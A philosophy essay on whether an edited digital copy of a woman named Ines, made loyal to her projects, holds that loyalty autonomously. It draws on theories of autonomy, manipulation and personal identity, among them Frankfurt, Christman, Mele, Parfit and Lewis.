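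Ines had the technicians edit the file and leave her own brain alone, which counts against this. If she had thought of the edit as her own resolution, she would have had as much reason to strengthen herself. She might answer that one of them has to stay flexible to judge which projects still deserve the effort. But then she does the judging and the copy does the work, which is how an employer treats staff. So the charge of disrespect could hold even if the copy is a continuation of Ines, because she has arranged for only one continuation to have a say.

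### Petersen's machine

*Designing People to Serve* (Petersen 2011) makes the best case for the other side. Petersen imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that can build an artificial person to almost any specification, and asks which people it would be wrong to build. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection might produce humans who are born taking unusual pleasure in mathematics, and we would not call them less autonomous than ourselves. But the machine could build a molecular duplicate of one of them today. If the evolved person is free and the duplicate is not, then two people can be exactly alike and differ in freedom because of how they came into existence. Petersen finds this hard to accept. He applies the same reasoning to people built to love helping others or doing laundry, because he thinks the object of a built-in desire makes no difference to how freely someone pursues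 it.

Such people would not be stuck with their desires either. Petersen (2007) points out in *The ethics of robot servitude* that Gandhi could reason himself out of acting on his craving for food, and a person built to love laundry might do the same with her love of laundry. Petersen says that making her keep doing it would then be slavery.

Bales cannot accept the step about duplicates, since he takes the case of Ann and Beth to show that people with matching minds can differ in autonomy. But suppose Petersen is right that origins make no difference. The copy's duplicate would be a woman who really did decide on Monday to devote herself to these projects and woke on Thursday still resolved. The copy would be as free as she is, but it would be equally free whoever had made Monday's decision. So Petersen's argument doesn't support the view that the copy made it.

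Petersen also uses Labradors, which people have bred to enjoy fetching. The dog itself clearly wants to fetch, wherever the desire came from. Bales answers that a Labrador has many desires that don't depend on ours, and often wants to keep fetching when its owner has had enough. This seems a useful test for the copy. If Ines tires of a project and the copy wants to continue, the copy's desire is at least partly independent of hers. A copy that loses interest when she does is more like Bales's servants than the dog.

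The second position faces a harder question about whom Ines has wronged. Petersen asks this about the maker of a person who loves laundry. That person did not exist before she had her desires, and if the maker had pushed another button, somebody else would have existed instead. So being made this way has not left her worse off. Ines could say the same of her copy, since she would not have made one without the prospect of loyalty.

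Bales replies that an act can be wrong without leaving anybody worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table, because he thinks she should eat something healthier, can wrong her even if the meal does her no harm. Gregory Kavka gives the example of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery, which seems wrong even if the child would rather be a slave than never have existed. Bales explains this with Smolkin's view that we wrong people by creating them if we give them lives that lack some of the central goods needed to flourish, one of which is autonomy.

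In any case, Ines's excuse is weaker than that of the person at the machine, because an unedited file existed on Tuesday. A mind started from that file would have had the copy's memories and most of its character, and it would be odd to call it somebody else merely because it was a little less devoted to Ines's projects. If Ines would otherwise have started that mind, the copy may have an ordinary complaint that she could have made it without the edit.

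Petersen admits that he sometimes finds something "ethically fishy" about the buttons he defends. He gives the feeling little weight because such reactions have often been wrong, especially about beings unlike ourselves. It is reasonable to distrust our unease about laundry robots for this reason, but the reason applies less well to a copy much like Ines.

### Making a mind or changing one

Bales and Petersen disagree about willing servants, but both confine their arguments to minds that want to serve from the beginning. Bales sets aside brainwashing that overwrites earlier desires, though he notes that AIs might undergo something like it in training. Petersen's defence covers only servants designed "from scratch". He leaves out brainwashing because he thinks it uncontroversially wrong to give an existing person servile desires that would have been against her will beforehand. In the later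 paper, he suggests that we object to designed desires because we confuse designing them with brainwashing someone who already has contrary ones.

With Ines's copy this may not be a confusion. The file already recorded her wish to see her friends when the technicians changed it on Wednesday, so if they weakened that wish, they were overwriting something. Chomanski draws a distinction that seems to support this. He compares a professor who slips a mind-control pill into a student's water, so that she will want an academic career, with a professor who instils a love of philosophy in a new student who has no idea what she wants to do. He thinks the pill is worse because it overrides capacities that the student developed independently of the professor. He argues that makers of artificial persons cannot do this, since an artificial person has no nature before someone programs it. But Ines had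 been developing the character in the file all her life, independently of the technicians.

However, only an existing mind can be brainwashed, and according to the second position the copy did not exist on Wednesday. Its supporters therefore cannot say that the technicians brainwashed the copy. If they are right that the copy was not there to consent, it is a new mind that somebody made by altering a record of an old one, and their complaint has to be about its creation, as Bales's is. Supporters of the first position have the opposite difficulty, because if the copy was there on Monday, the technicians did overwrite an existing person's desires. But she had asked them to, and Petersen condemns only changes that go against the person's earlier will.

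Bradley and Saad do not think cases like the Person-o-Matic can excuse what the company does to Emma, because the company cannot write in her values at the outset and has to cultivate them through long training. Emma is conscious for much of that training, whereas no mind was running while the technicians edited Ines's file. The copy therefore resembles a product of the machine in what it has been through, but it resembles Emma in what its makers started with. Neither comparison justifies calling the edit simply brainwashing or creation.

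### Whether Ines is manipulative

A critic can avoid the question of when the copy began to exist by criticizing its maker instead. Chomanski has also argued that people who build willing servants show the vice of manipulativeness. Following Marcia Baron, he takes manipulative people to be too ready to think it is up to them to arrange matters so that others act as they want. He argues that programmers who give a mind an overwhelming desire to serve have all but closed off every other life before it can consider one, and have ignored its ability to weigh reasons. He concedes that the servants could be fully autonomous on some accounts of autonomy, and that making them might do more good than harm, but holds that their makers would still be manipulative.

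He has strangers in mind, and people often steer themselves without this vice. We call a man sensible if he puts his alarm clock across the room so that he has to get up. If Ines is related to the copy as that man is to himself the next morning, the charge fails. But a shared character doesn't establish that relation, since someone who drugged her very similar twin to make her more helpful would not be excused by their resemblance.

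It might even make things worse. Ines knows better than anyone what moves the copy, and an unedited copy would have been very easy to persuade because it would have woken up already accepting her reasons. She ordered an edit instead, which ensured that the result would not depend on what the copy thought.

The copy may see nothing wrong with this. It has Ines's character, including any willingness to manage other people, and it remembers thinking that the plan was a good one, so any later complaint about the edit would be a little embarrassing. But the copy could still have been wronged, just as a swindler can be the victim of a swindle.

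If Chomanski's charge is right, we have reason to think worse of Ines. But he allows that a manipulative maker may produce an autonomous mind, so the charge alone cannot show that the copy's loyalty is not its own.

### Motives that an earlier self chose

Supporters of the first position can answer that ordinary people are in much the same situation as the copy. Consider a surgeon of fifty who chose medicine at nineteen because she wanted people to admire her. She no longer cares about admiration and finds it hard to like the girl who did, but she cannot imagine wanting to do anything else. Nobody would say that a stranger had chosen her career. The copy is closer to Monday's Ines than the surgeon is to the girl, so if the surgeon's vocation is her own, the copy's loyalty should be its own too.

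This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the edit has made Ines a stranger to the copy. Changes as great as those in Matheson's Tracy may weaken a person's claim to her earlier choices, but changes like the surgeon's happen to almost everyone. But the reply does not answer the argument from consent, which relies on the choice having been made by someone else, not on the copy's being unlike Ines. The surgeon applied to medical school herself, however much she has changed since.

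The surgeon has also had thirty years in which she could have left, and her staying is part of what makes the work her own, whereas the copy has had only a morning. And Ines is still at home benefiting from the copy's work, while the surgeon's nineteen-year-old self is not a separate person living on the surgeon's earnings.

Supporters of the first position can remove this last difference by supposing that Ines dies in her sleep on Tuesday night, after the scan. The technicians carry out her instructions, and on Thursday a mind wakes up that remembers deciding to finish her projects and starts work on them. Many people would be tempted to say that Ines was keeping her resolution, though this mind would be no different from the copy in the original story. Anyone who holds that Ines signed up somebody else must therefore say either that this mind is somebody else too, or that her death on Tuesday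 could make Monday's decision the copy's own.

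## The view that the copy's own mind decides, whatever its past

The mind that wakes after Ines dies in her sleep has the same character, memories and loyalty as the copy in the original story. People who take the third position think that if two minds are alike, either both are autonomous in their loyalty or neither is. On this view, Ines's decision on Monday matters only through its effects on the mind that wakes.

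### Willing and unwilling addicts

This view usually starts from Frankfurt's claim that standing wholeheartedly behind a desire makes it one's own. As Talbert explains, Frankfurt imagines two addicts who cannot resist their drug but differ in their attitude to the craving. The willing addict approves of his craving and wants it to move him, and we may blame him for giving in to it. The unwilling addict rejects hers and experiences it as an alien force, so she may not be fully responsible.

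Suppose that on Friday the copy wants to finish Ines's grant application, wants that desire to move it, and has no reservations. On Frankfurt's account, its loyalty is its own, even if it could not have stopped being loyal. If it worked for Ines while wishing that it didn't care about her projects, it would be like the unwilling addict, and reminding it of Monday's decision would not make its loyalty its own.

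Fischer and Ravizza object that brainwashers could instil the approval along with the desire. Frankfurt doesn't think this refutes his view, because he holds people responsible even for acting on a character that a manipulator gave them. If a rival stole Ines's file, edited it to produce devotion to himself, and added a vivid memory of having chosen this, the mind he started would be as wholehearted as Ines's copy. Many people would feel that it had lost something Ines's copy may have kept, but on Frankfurt's theory the two minds differ only in how their makers behaved.

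Frankfurt's theory also faces a regress. Wanting to be moved by a desire is itself a desire, and we can ask why that one should count as what the copy itself wants. Frankfurt replies that a decisive commitment extends to all the higher levels. Talbert avoids the levels by asking, as in his account of blame, whether a person treats a desire as a reason for acting. But an edited copy would treat Ines's deadlines as reasons because the technicians gave it that tendency, so this is poor evidence that it governs itself.

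### The hypnotised bank robber

Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, agrees with Frankfurt that only the present mind matters, but he considers more of it. In his example, Larry goes on stage with a hypnotist who he believes will cure his fear of clowns. The hypnotist instead implants a desire to rob a bank and a desire to be moved by it. Larry robs the bank the next day and meets Frankfurt's condition. Matheson thinks Larry is not responsible because the desire has no support in the rest of his psychology. He isn't the sort of person who robs banks, his memories don't lead up to a robbery, and he has no plans that follow from one.

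Matheson proposes that a person owns a motive if it is part of, or partly grounded in, a coherent set of psychological states. He allows these states to conflict, since someone can be responsible for giving to charity while also wanting to keep the money. His test is whether an ideal narrator who knows everything in the person's present mind could tell an intelligible story about why she acted as she did.

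Such a narrator could easily make sense of the copy. It is finishing the application because it has long cared about these projects, remembers having too little time for them, and remembers deciding that a loyal copy was the answer. Monday's decision does help the copy here, because it helps explain the loyalty. But Matheson does not require the memories to be true. He discusses Mele's case of a sweet-natured woman who wakes with a killer's values after manipulators implant them, and argues that the values aren't her own because she still has a kind person's memories. If the manipulators also gave her false memories to match, Matheson sees no good reason to deny that she is responsible for the murder she commits.

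On this view, a forged memory of deciding would support the copy's claim to own its devotion as well as an accurate one would, so the thief's copy would own its devotion too. If the technicians had deleted the memory of Monday, the copy might find its devotion baffling, and its claim to own that devotion would be weaker even though Ines had made the same decision.

### Starting without a past

Theories of this kind require that a mind with no past of its own can be responsible for what it does. McKenna argues that historical theorists have not refuted views like Frankfurt's, and in an earlier paper he offered the case of Suzie Instant, who comes into existence with the psychology of a healthy adult and beliefs about a past she never had. If Suzie thinks clearly and acts on what she cares about, she seems able to act freely at once. Matheson compares such agents to a cake, which normally takes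 time to bake but would still be a cake if a god created it in an instant. The comparison with sunburn supports the opposite view, because a burn that the sun didn't cause is not a sunburn.

If Suzie can govern herself on her first morning, the copy's lack of a past doesn't by itself show that it can't. But her case doesn't require that her maker wanted anything from her, so it doesn't answer Bales, who objects to minds designed for the designer's own use, not to minds that merely lack a past.

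Cyr gives a more general argument in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*. Nobody chooses the character they start with, which Cyr calls constitutive luck. A child's first responsible act must come from a character the child was not responsible for having. So if anyone is ever responsible for anything, people can be responsible even when their characters are entirely a matter of luck. Cyr sees no relevant difference between such a child and a victim of manipulation, and concludes that the victim can be responsible too.

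Mele replies that the child usually had some control over its values, because it could learn from the consequences of what it did, whereas the victim had none. Cyr answers with two boys, Tony and Anton. Tony grew up in the ordinary way, and Anton is exactly like him except that somebody has just given him Tony's values. Neither is responsible for having those values, so Cyr thinks that if Tony is responsible for acting on them, Anton is too. He admits that defenders of historical conditions will probably judge the case differently. If the copy's history starts on Thursday, the copy is in Anton's position. If Ines's past counts as its own, it is better off than Tony, because it has decades of reflection behind its values.

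On Cyr's "history-sensitive structuralism", a person's present mind determines whether she is responsible at all, but her past affects how responsible she is. Luck reduces control, and the less control people had over the character they act from, the less responsible they are. After the brainwashing, Beth is responsible for staying late to review a manuscript, but less so than Ann. Beth can become more responsible by reflecting on her new values and revising or endorsing them, as children do when they grow up.

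One advantage of this view is that it doesn't need a sharp line between influence and manipulation. Mele allows that Carl is responsible for eating a snack after a manipulator's subliminal message gives him a moderate urge to eat, but holds that brainwashing like Beth's removes responsibility altogether. Cyr points out that we could strengthen the message little by little, and that Mele seems to need a point at which Carl's responsibility suddenly disappears. Loyalty edits could form a similar series, from slightly more enthusiasm for Ines's projects to a devotion that crowds out everything else, and it would be strange if one small step in the middle took away the copy's autonomy.

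Cyr writes about responsibility, but he measures it by control, so his view extends fairly easily to autonomy. The copy would then be slightly autonomous in its loyalty from the moment it woke, and would become more so as it lived with that loyalty and thought about it. Ines's endorsement could make the copy more autonomous at the start only if it made the loyalty less a matter of luck for the copy. If Ines is a different person from the copy, her endorsement cannot do that, and the copy's character is as much a matter of luck as that of the thief's copy.

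Even if Monday's decision is its own, the copy may owe its new values largely to luck if the edit was drastic. Cyr discusses Marcela Herdova's argument that people cannot rationally choose a major change in their own values for the reasons that might justify it, because they cannot grasp in advance what the change would be like. He grants this for the sake of argument and considers a despicable man who undergoes a religious conversion. The convert can be responsible for the good he now does, but much less so than someone who had worked to acquire the same character. A copy with radically altered values would resemble the convert, even if Ines had asked for the alteration.

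### Putting the copy through Christman's tests

Christman took another route. On his account a person's past matters, but it is her own attitude to that past that counts. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, set out:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended.
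2. Her lack of resistance was not due to factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Suppose first that Ines counts as the person who attended. She thought about the edit on Monday, knew when the technicians would make it, and could have called to stop them. She was well informed and in her right mind, so the loyalty seems to pass. Christman would not object that the process was peculiar. In a note he says that for any process that supposedly subverts autonomy, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. He thinks we should not deny her autonomy just because she chose unconventional means.

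Ines nearly fits this description, but the woman in Christman's note wants the process to form her own choices. In his test, too, the same person attends to a desire's development and ends up with the desire. Ines attended to the development of a desire that only the copy ended up with, and the copy attended to it only if Ines's past is its own.

No mind was running during the edit, so if only the copy counts, we have to use the hypothetical part of Christman's first condition and ask whether the copy would have resisted if it had been able to watch. The answer depends on which mind we imagine watching. An unedited copy might well have objected, whereas the edited one would probably have been happy for the technicians to continue. Christman's conditions include no rule for choosing between these observers, so the copy can pass or fail depending on which one we choose.

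In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele, Christman concedes that hypothetical tests are a weak point because irrelevant and accidental factors may affect what the person would have done. For the copy, the most important factor is the edit itself, which is not accidental. Christman also mentions that someone can love playing the piano but hate how a bad-tempered teacher taught her. The copy might similarly enjoy its work but resent what the technicians did on Wednesday. Its loyalty could then fail the 1991 test, even though the pianist's love of playing seems to be her own.

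Weimer reports that Christman later asked instead whether a person would feel alienated from a motive after sustained critical reflection on it, in light of an adequate description of how it arose. This test deals better with the pianist, who can dislike her lessons without feeling that her playing is foreign to her.

This view also gives Ines's endorsement a smaller role. If Ines is the one who reflects, then on Monday she could consider only a plan and a form of the motive she did not yet have. Her comfort with the idea does not show that a mind with the motive would be comfortable with it. Even someone who believes the copy shares Ines's past has to ask how the copy feels once the loyalty is in place. Monday's decision then becomes part of the history the copy reflects on.

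Much depends on what counts as an adequate description of the copy's past. Someone might tell the copy, "You decided this on Monday," or tell it that on Monday a woman who would never have to do the work decided that the copy should. If it felt at ease after the first description and cheated after the second, we would have learnt only that the wording affects it. A fair test would include both accounts, mention that Ines left her own brain unedited, and give the copy time to think. If the copy still did not feel alienated from its loyalty, it would pass.

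### Approval that comes with the edit

But the copy may pass the test because the technicians edited it. If they can make a mind want to serve Ines, they can presumably make it content to have been edited. Weimer criticises Christman's later test on similar grounds. How a person would respond to her history depends on the mind she has now, so the test does not easily distinguish Ann from Beth.

Christman had made a similar complaint about other theories in 1991. He argued, against those who look for harmony among a person's desires, that conditioning could produce a coherent set of desires, or even a coherent life. Robert Young had suggested that people are autonomous if, once they discover how socialisation shaped their desires, they can either identify with those desires or free themselves of the ones they dislike. Christman objected that severe conditioning might control whether people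 identify with a desire even after they learn its source. A copy that learns what happened on Wednesday and cheerfully returns to work could be an example.

Christman can exclude some edits by requiring that nothing inhibit the copy's reflection. This would rule out an edit that made the copy anxious or sleepy whenever it wondered about its loyalty. But Weimer's point about mind control applies here, since the technicians need only change the values the copy starts from when it reflects, which wouldn't inhibit its reflection.

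Ines's approval does not have this defect, because she gave it two days before the edit, so it might serve as a check on the copy's approval. Mele's condition against bypassing allows something similar through two exceptions, which Weimer reports. One is for a person who arranged the bypassing herself. The other is for a person who has, or used to have, attitudes that would support her identifying with the motive, unless those attitudes are themselves unsheddable results of bypassing she did not ask for.

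Whether the copy arranged the edit, or used to have Ines's attitudes, depends on whether it shares her past. But it may now have attitudes that support its loyalty. Suppose the technicians strengthened the copy's devotion but didn't change its belief that Ines's projects are worth doing. This belief would support the loyalty even if the copy began to exist only on Thursday, and the copy might give up its loyalty if the projects turned out badly. A mind copied from someone who despised the projects would have no such support, however contented the edit made it.

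So Ines's approval on Monday is evidence about which of the copy's attitudes the technicians did not create. If the edit was thorough, her approval is better evidence than the copy's, but still imperfect because she was approving work she would not have to do. An unedited copy that knew it was a copy could give a closer check. If it approved, we would have some reason to believe that the edited copy's contentment did not come only from the edit. If it was horrified, Ines's approval would count for much less.

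### Getting a loyalty and keeping it

Mele had a different objection to Christman's 1991 test. Its conditions concern how a desire developed, and a desire that meets them counts as autonomous for as long as the person has it. Mele's counterexample was Alice, an addiction specialist whose craving meets the conditions but who later wants to lose it and can't.

In correspondence, Christman told Mele that he wanted his rationality requirement to cover a person's present state of mind as well as the time when the desire was developing. Mele called this a promising step. But it would not handle Alice's case, because she is thinking rationally when she decides that the craving has to go. In his published reply, Christman suggests that defects in a person's present motivation have more to do with positive freedom, which he describes as the power to put one's desires to good effect, than with autonomy.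 He might then say that Alice is autonomous in her craving but not free, which is an awkward thing to say of somebody who is trying to get rid of the craving. Christman later abandoned the 1991 model.

So even if the copy fully inherited the original's decision, that decision would apply only to how the copy acquired its loyalty. Whether the copy continues to hold that loyalty autonomously depends on what happens after it wakes.

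Weimer begins by rejecting two proposals. The first is that people hold a motive autonomously only if they can give it up. This is too strict, because Martin Luther could not have abandoned his convictions when he defended them at the Diet of Worms, and they still seem to have been his own. The second is Mele's earlier suggestion that people must be able to give up the motive if they rationally judge that they should. Weimer thinks this is too lenient, and describes another addict who has great willpower and a place in rehabilitation if she wants it. She could stop if she decided to, but the drug keeps her from ever thinking clearly about whether she should.

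He concludes that, to be autonomous, people must be disposed and able to review a motive rationally when disturbing or unexpected evidence calls for it, and able to give it up if the review shows they should. They don't have to keep questioning themselves. Even Luther would look less autonomous if, the night before he spoke, he had been unable to take in proof that the biblical passages he relied on were forgeries.

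The copy therefore needs information. Weimer allows people to dismiss an old argument without much thought if they considered it when they formed the motive. If Ines considered on Monday that the work would be dull, the copy may not need to reconsider its loyalty each time it is bored, provided that her thinking counts as its own. But some things will be new to it, such as how it feels to do the work while Ines goes out, or that she has stopped believing in one of the projects. A copy that hears only what Ines wants it to hear may never have reason to review its loyalty, and its calm would then be weak evidence that it is autonomous.

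Ines also cannot settle in advance when a review is due. Weimer takes the idea of review from Richard Arneson, who lets people decide for themselves how much contrary evidence should trigger one. In Weimer's example, Alice resolves to reconsider her addiction only if her husband asks her to. She ought to rethink that resolution if she learns that he means to use the addiction against her in a custody case. Weimer also argues that whether evidence calls for a review of the addiction itself is a matter of fact, which her resolution can't change. Suppose Ines had the technicians give the copy an intention to reconsider only when she says so. She benefits from the copy's work, so she may be as poor a judge of the right moment as the husband. And if other evidence gave the copy good reason to reconsider, its inability to do so would impair its autonomy, however freely Ines had chosen the rule.

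A review of its loyalty also takes time, and a copy may not have much. A human employee can return to a doubt days later. But if technicians shut the copy down every evening and restart it each morning from the same saved file, it remembers deciding to be loyal and forgets any reason it has since found to stop. Such a copy might review its loyalty sensibly on any given afternoon and still be unable to reach a conclusion that takes a week.

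Finally, the copy has to be able to give the loyalty up. It need not do so by willpower alone, since Weimer counts access to rehabilitation as part of what enables his second addict to shed her craving. For the copy, the equivalent might be a technician who would reverse the edit on request. Tuesday's file would make that easier, because it records how strongly Ines cared about her projects before anyone interfered. The copy would have to know about the offer and be able to accept it without Ines's permission, and accepting would have to let it keep its memories and friendships since Thursday.

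Even a copy that had the facts, a year to consider them and a way out that it chose not to take would be judging its loyalty by values that the technicians had altered. Weimer accepts that a brainwashed person could meet his conditions, so he treats them as necessary for autonomy but not sufficient, and expects a historical theory to add a requirement about how the motive developed. Followers of Frankfurt or Matheson have no such requirement. If they adopted Weimer's conditions, they would have to say that the thief's copy also governs itself once it meets them.

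## Whether the copy shares the original's past

If the copy's autonomy depends on how its loyalty developed, it matters where the copy's past begins. Minutelings, cloned bodies that wake with an actual person's psychology and live for a minute, raise the same problem. Mele imagines a minuteling and an ordinary adult with the same psychological profile in exactly similar situations that require an immediate, morally important decision. The adult is a normal, responsible agent, but Mele says he is agnostic about whether the minuteling is responsible.

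This decision may be the minuteling's first action if, as Mele believes, the minuteling and its source are two persons, but not if they are one person in two places. On a positive historical condition, nobody can be responsible for a first action, so a copy that was new on Thursday morning could not be responsible for sitting down to work, but one with Ines's decades of action behind it could be. Likewise, the copy made Monday's decision if it and Ines are one person in two places, but not if they are two persons and only Ines was there on Monday. Some philosophers count the people in ways that fit neither description.

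### When both successors are alive

Ines and the copy both continue from Monday, but they are plainly two individuals. Gustafsson (2018), in *Non-branching personal persistence*, looks for a reductionist way to handle such cases. Reductionism is the view that a person's existence consists in more basic facts, as a nation's existence consists in citizens organising themselves on a territory. On this view, being the same person over time consists in some connection between earlier and later stages of a life. Theories differ on whether that connection is psychological, such as memory, or a large enough share of the same brain, or the same stream of consciousness. Only the psychological theories give the copy much chance of having existed on Monday, because it has none of Ines's brain and its experience began when the technicians started a file.

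Psychological theorists usually add a non-branching clause so that two people can't both be the one who decided. In an early version by Parfit, which Gustafsson quotes, X and Y are the same person if they are psychologically continuous and nobody else who is alive at the same time as either is continuous with the other. On Thursday, Ines and the copy are both alive and both continuous with Monday's Ines, so neither passes this test. Both are therefore new people, and nobody alive on Thursday made Monday's decision.

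The clause also makes the copy's past depend on when Ines dies. If she dies in her sleep on Tuesday, the copy has no rival and made Monday's decision itself. If she dies on Saturday instead, the clause, read literally, implies that the copy on Thursday did not make the decision, because it had a rival then, but that the copy on Sunday did, even though they are the same person. Gustafsson objects to the clause with a divided-brain case of this structure, in which one half outlives the other. The clause has a problem even if Ines and the copy are never alive together. If Ines lives through Wednesday and dies that night, both Wednesday's Ines and the copy count as the person who decided on Monday, although neither is continuous with the other.

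Gustafsson proposes a better clause. But Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, describes a principle that counts against all such clauses, which is that whether someone is identical with an earlier person can depend only on those two and the relations between them. The principle is attractive in the copy's case, since it is hard to believe that the copy's loyalty could become self-chosen because a woman across town had died.

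Robert Nozick accepted this kind of dependence and made it a rule. As Woike, Collard and Hood (2020) explain in *Putting your money where your self is*, a later person is the original only if they are the original's closest continuer, and close enough. Ines would almost certainly be the closest continuer, since she has the body and the unedited character. But Nozick thought that people's own views about what matters in themselves help determine who they are, so someone who cared only about her memories might judge that Ines and the copy tie. If two continuers tie, Nozick thought it most plausible that the original no longer exists.

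Animalists, who hold that each of us is a human animal, avoid these difficulties. The animal that decided on Monday went home on Tuesday, and the copy is not that animal, whether or not Ines lives. Animalists have more trouble with brain transplants. Suppose surgeons put Brown's brain into Robinson's skull and the patient wakes with Brown's memories and character. According to Noonan, most modern philosophers have found it undeniable that the patient is Brown.

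### Accounts that put the copy there on Monday

Parfit came to think that losing one's identity through division matters much less than we suppose. If Ines faced division, she would have no reason to fear it as she fears death, because each successor would be related to her in the way that makes ordinary survival worth wanting. A defender of the copy could argue similarly that, although the copy did not strictly make the original's past decision, it has everything that makes one's own earlier decisions important. This goes beyond Parfit's main argument, which concerns what we should want for the future. It would be foolish to choose division to escape torture if both successors would be tortured. That supports Parfit, but it tells us little about who made the decision on Monday.

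If continuity is what matters, the copy might also inherit too much. *Fission, sameness, and survival* raises the objection that the relation Parfit describes also holds between one successor and the other. If Ines decided on Friday to take up a new project, the copy might then inherit that decision without ever hearing of it. As Gustafsson reads Parfit, however, the chain of connections has to run in one direction in time. A chain from Friday's Ines to the copy would go back to Tuesday's scan and then forward again, so it would not count.

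David Lewis kept identity and gave up the assumption that only one person was present on Monday. On his view, a person is a series of stages, and two persons can share some stages, as two bus routes can share a street before they part. One series runs from Ines's birth through Monday to her life at home. Another runs through the same Monday to the file and the copy. So two people were sitting in Ines's chair, and both decided. Oddly, the number of people who decided on Monday then depends on what happened on Thursday. If the file had become unreadable, only one person would have decided.

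This helps the copy less than it might hope. Noonan, who defends Lewis's view against an ethical objection, explains that before a division neither person can pick itself out by thinking "I". Each can only think "we", which may mean "all of us" or "some of us". When Ines thought that she would be at home on Thursday, she was right about one of the two people in the chair and wrong about the other. The copy can truly say at most, "We decided that one of us would serve." This resembles agreeing to draw lots for a job, where the loser has agreed to do the job, except that people who draw lots know they may lose, and Ines took it for granted that she would be the one at home.

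Walker (2020), in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, rejects Lewis's account but agrees that persons can branch. He relies on the distinction between types and tokens. If "loyal" appears twice on a page, it is one word type with two tokens. In the same way, Ines and the copy could be two tokens of one person, who decided on Monday. But only one of those tokens gets up on Thursday and does the work, so we can still ask whether that token chose to. The type also has to survive the edit. Two printings of a novel can differ by a few misprints, but a printing with a different ending is arguably another book, and a thorough edit might likewise make the copy a token of a different person.

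Identity might even hold in one direction only. *Asymmetric personal identity* (Sider, 2018) explores this possibility through a version of James Thurber's Walter Mitty, who imagines all day that he is a caped crime-fighter, while each night somebody gets out of his bed and really fights crime. If the copy's case is similar, the copy was Ines on Monday, although Monday's Ines was never going to be the copy. This fits how things seem to each of them, since the copy remembers Monday as its own and Ines expected to be at home. But the decision would be a strange one to inherit, because the copy would have chosen its loyalty at a time when it had no selfish reason to care what became of the copy.

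The verdicts in the table assume that the edit leaves the copy psychologically continuous with Monday's Ines.

| Account | What the copy is | Who made Monday's decision, if Ines is alive | Who made it, if Ines died on Tuesday night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-branching continuity | A new person | Nobody alive on Thursday | The copy |
| Closest continuer | A new person | Ines, almost certainly | The copy, if it is close enough |
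| Parfit on what matters | A new person who has what matters in survival | Strictly nobody alive on Thursday, though for Parfit this matters little | The copy |
| Lewis | A person who shared Ines's life until the scan | Both Ines and the copy | Both, though only the copy is still alive |
| Walker | Another token of the same person | The person of whom both are tokens | The same person, with the copy as the surviving token |
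| Bodily or animal accounts | A new individual | Ines alone | Ines alone |

All of these accounts start with identity and work towards the decision. Monton (2014), in *Morality Grounds Personal Identity*, thinks instead that objective facts about moral responsibility determine who is the same person as whom. A woman of eighty can be the same person as the three-year-old who stole gum without being responsible for the theft, as long as she is responsible for what she did a moment ago, and was then responsible for what she did a moment before that, and so on back. If Monton is right, we have to settle whether the copy is responsible for what was done on Monday before we can say whether it was there. We then couldn't use a theory of identity to prove that the copy chose its own loyalty.

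### What people say about duplicates

Philosophers often defend their accounts by appealing to what we would naturally judge. Parfit imagined a student who divides his mind for a few minutes in an exam, works on a problem in two ways and then reunites it. He thought it natural to say that the student was one person throughout. But if the two streams of thought were in separate bodies, which might live at opposite ends of the earth, he thought calling them one person would become intolerable.

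Weaver and Turri (2018), in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, found that most people accept that one person can continue as two. They ran six online experiments, each with between 100 and 154 participants in the United States. In the first, participants read about Derek, who steps into a teletransporter on Earth. In the version half of them read, one figure steps out at his wife's flat on Venus and another at his mother's on Mars, and each woman hugs her visitor. Of these participants, 70% said the best description was that Derek had hugged his wife and his mother. When the story had only one figure, 86% said that Derek had hugged his wife and someone else had hugged his mother. The result was similar for a story in which surgeons put half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies, where 73% said he had hugged both women.

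The belief was less firm than it appears from these numbers. When the researchers asked where Derek was at the end, only 56% ticked both planets in the first experiment, and 51% ticked both recovery rooms in the second. In the fourth experiment, however, the length of the separation made no significant difference to the belief. Two figures rested for a second, an hour or a week, then fetched Derek's shirt from Venus and his trousers from Mars. Overall, 80% said that Derek had fetched both.

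These stories differ from Ines's in two important ways. Derek's house on Earth is empty after he presses the button, so nobody has to compare a duplicate with an original still at home. And in every experiment after the second, the two figures re-enter the teletransporter and one man steps out on Earth with both the shirt and the trousers (or, in one version, both of his children). That makes these later stories more like Parfit's exam than Weaver and Turri acknowledge when they present their results as evidence against him. The first two experiments do not have this problem. Weaver and Turri also leave open whether people would say the same about a hundred duplicates, or about duplicates whose characters had changed.

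The wording of such questions can also mislead, because people use "the same person" loosely, as when they say that somebody has not been the same person since the divorce. *One—But Not the Same* raises the concern that the phrase may not express strict identity. Weaver and Turri partly avoid this problem by asking whether Derek himself did the hugging.

Woike and colleagues asked participants to imagine that an accident in hyperspace would split them into two people. Their memories and knowledge, personality, body, friends and possessions would each go to one successor or the other, which gave 32 possible combinations. In the first study, 704 people divided $100,000 of compensation between the two successors. In the second, 821 people chose which successor should receive an indivisible inheritance. Memory and personality mattered most in both studies. In the second, the odds of choosing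 a successor were more than nine times as high if it had the memories, and nearly four times as high if it had the personality. Having the original's body raised the odds by only about 50%.

On average, Woike and colleagues' participants rejected the statement that they were now two people, though many accepted it, especially when memory and personality had gone to different successors. The copy would do well by these standards, since it has all of Ines's memories up to the scan and most of her character. But Ines has them too, whereas each trait in the study went to only one successor. No participants in either set of studies were asked whether Derek's duplicates or the travellers' successors had to keep a promise made before the split.

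### Inheriting a decision

We can describe the copy's memory of Monday without settling whether the copy was there. Sydney Shoemaker coined the term "quasi-memory" for a state just like a memory, except that having it does not imply that one had the experience oneself. The copy quasi-remembers deciding, because Monday's decision caused its memory in the right way. The mind that the thief started from Ines's stolen file does not quasi-remember choosing to serve him, since nobody made that choice. Ordinary memory is quasi-memory of one's own past. So when the copy says, "I remember deciding," it assumes that the decision is part of its own past, which is what its memory is supposed to show.

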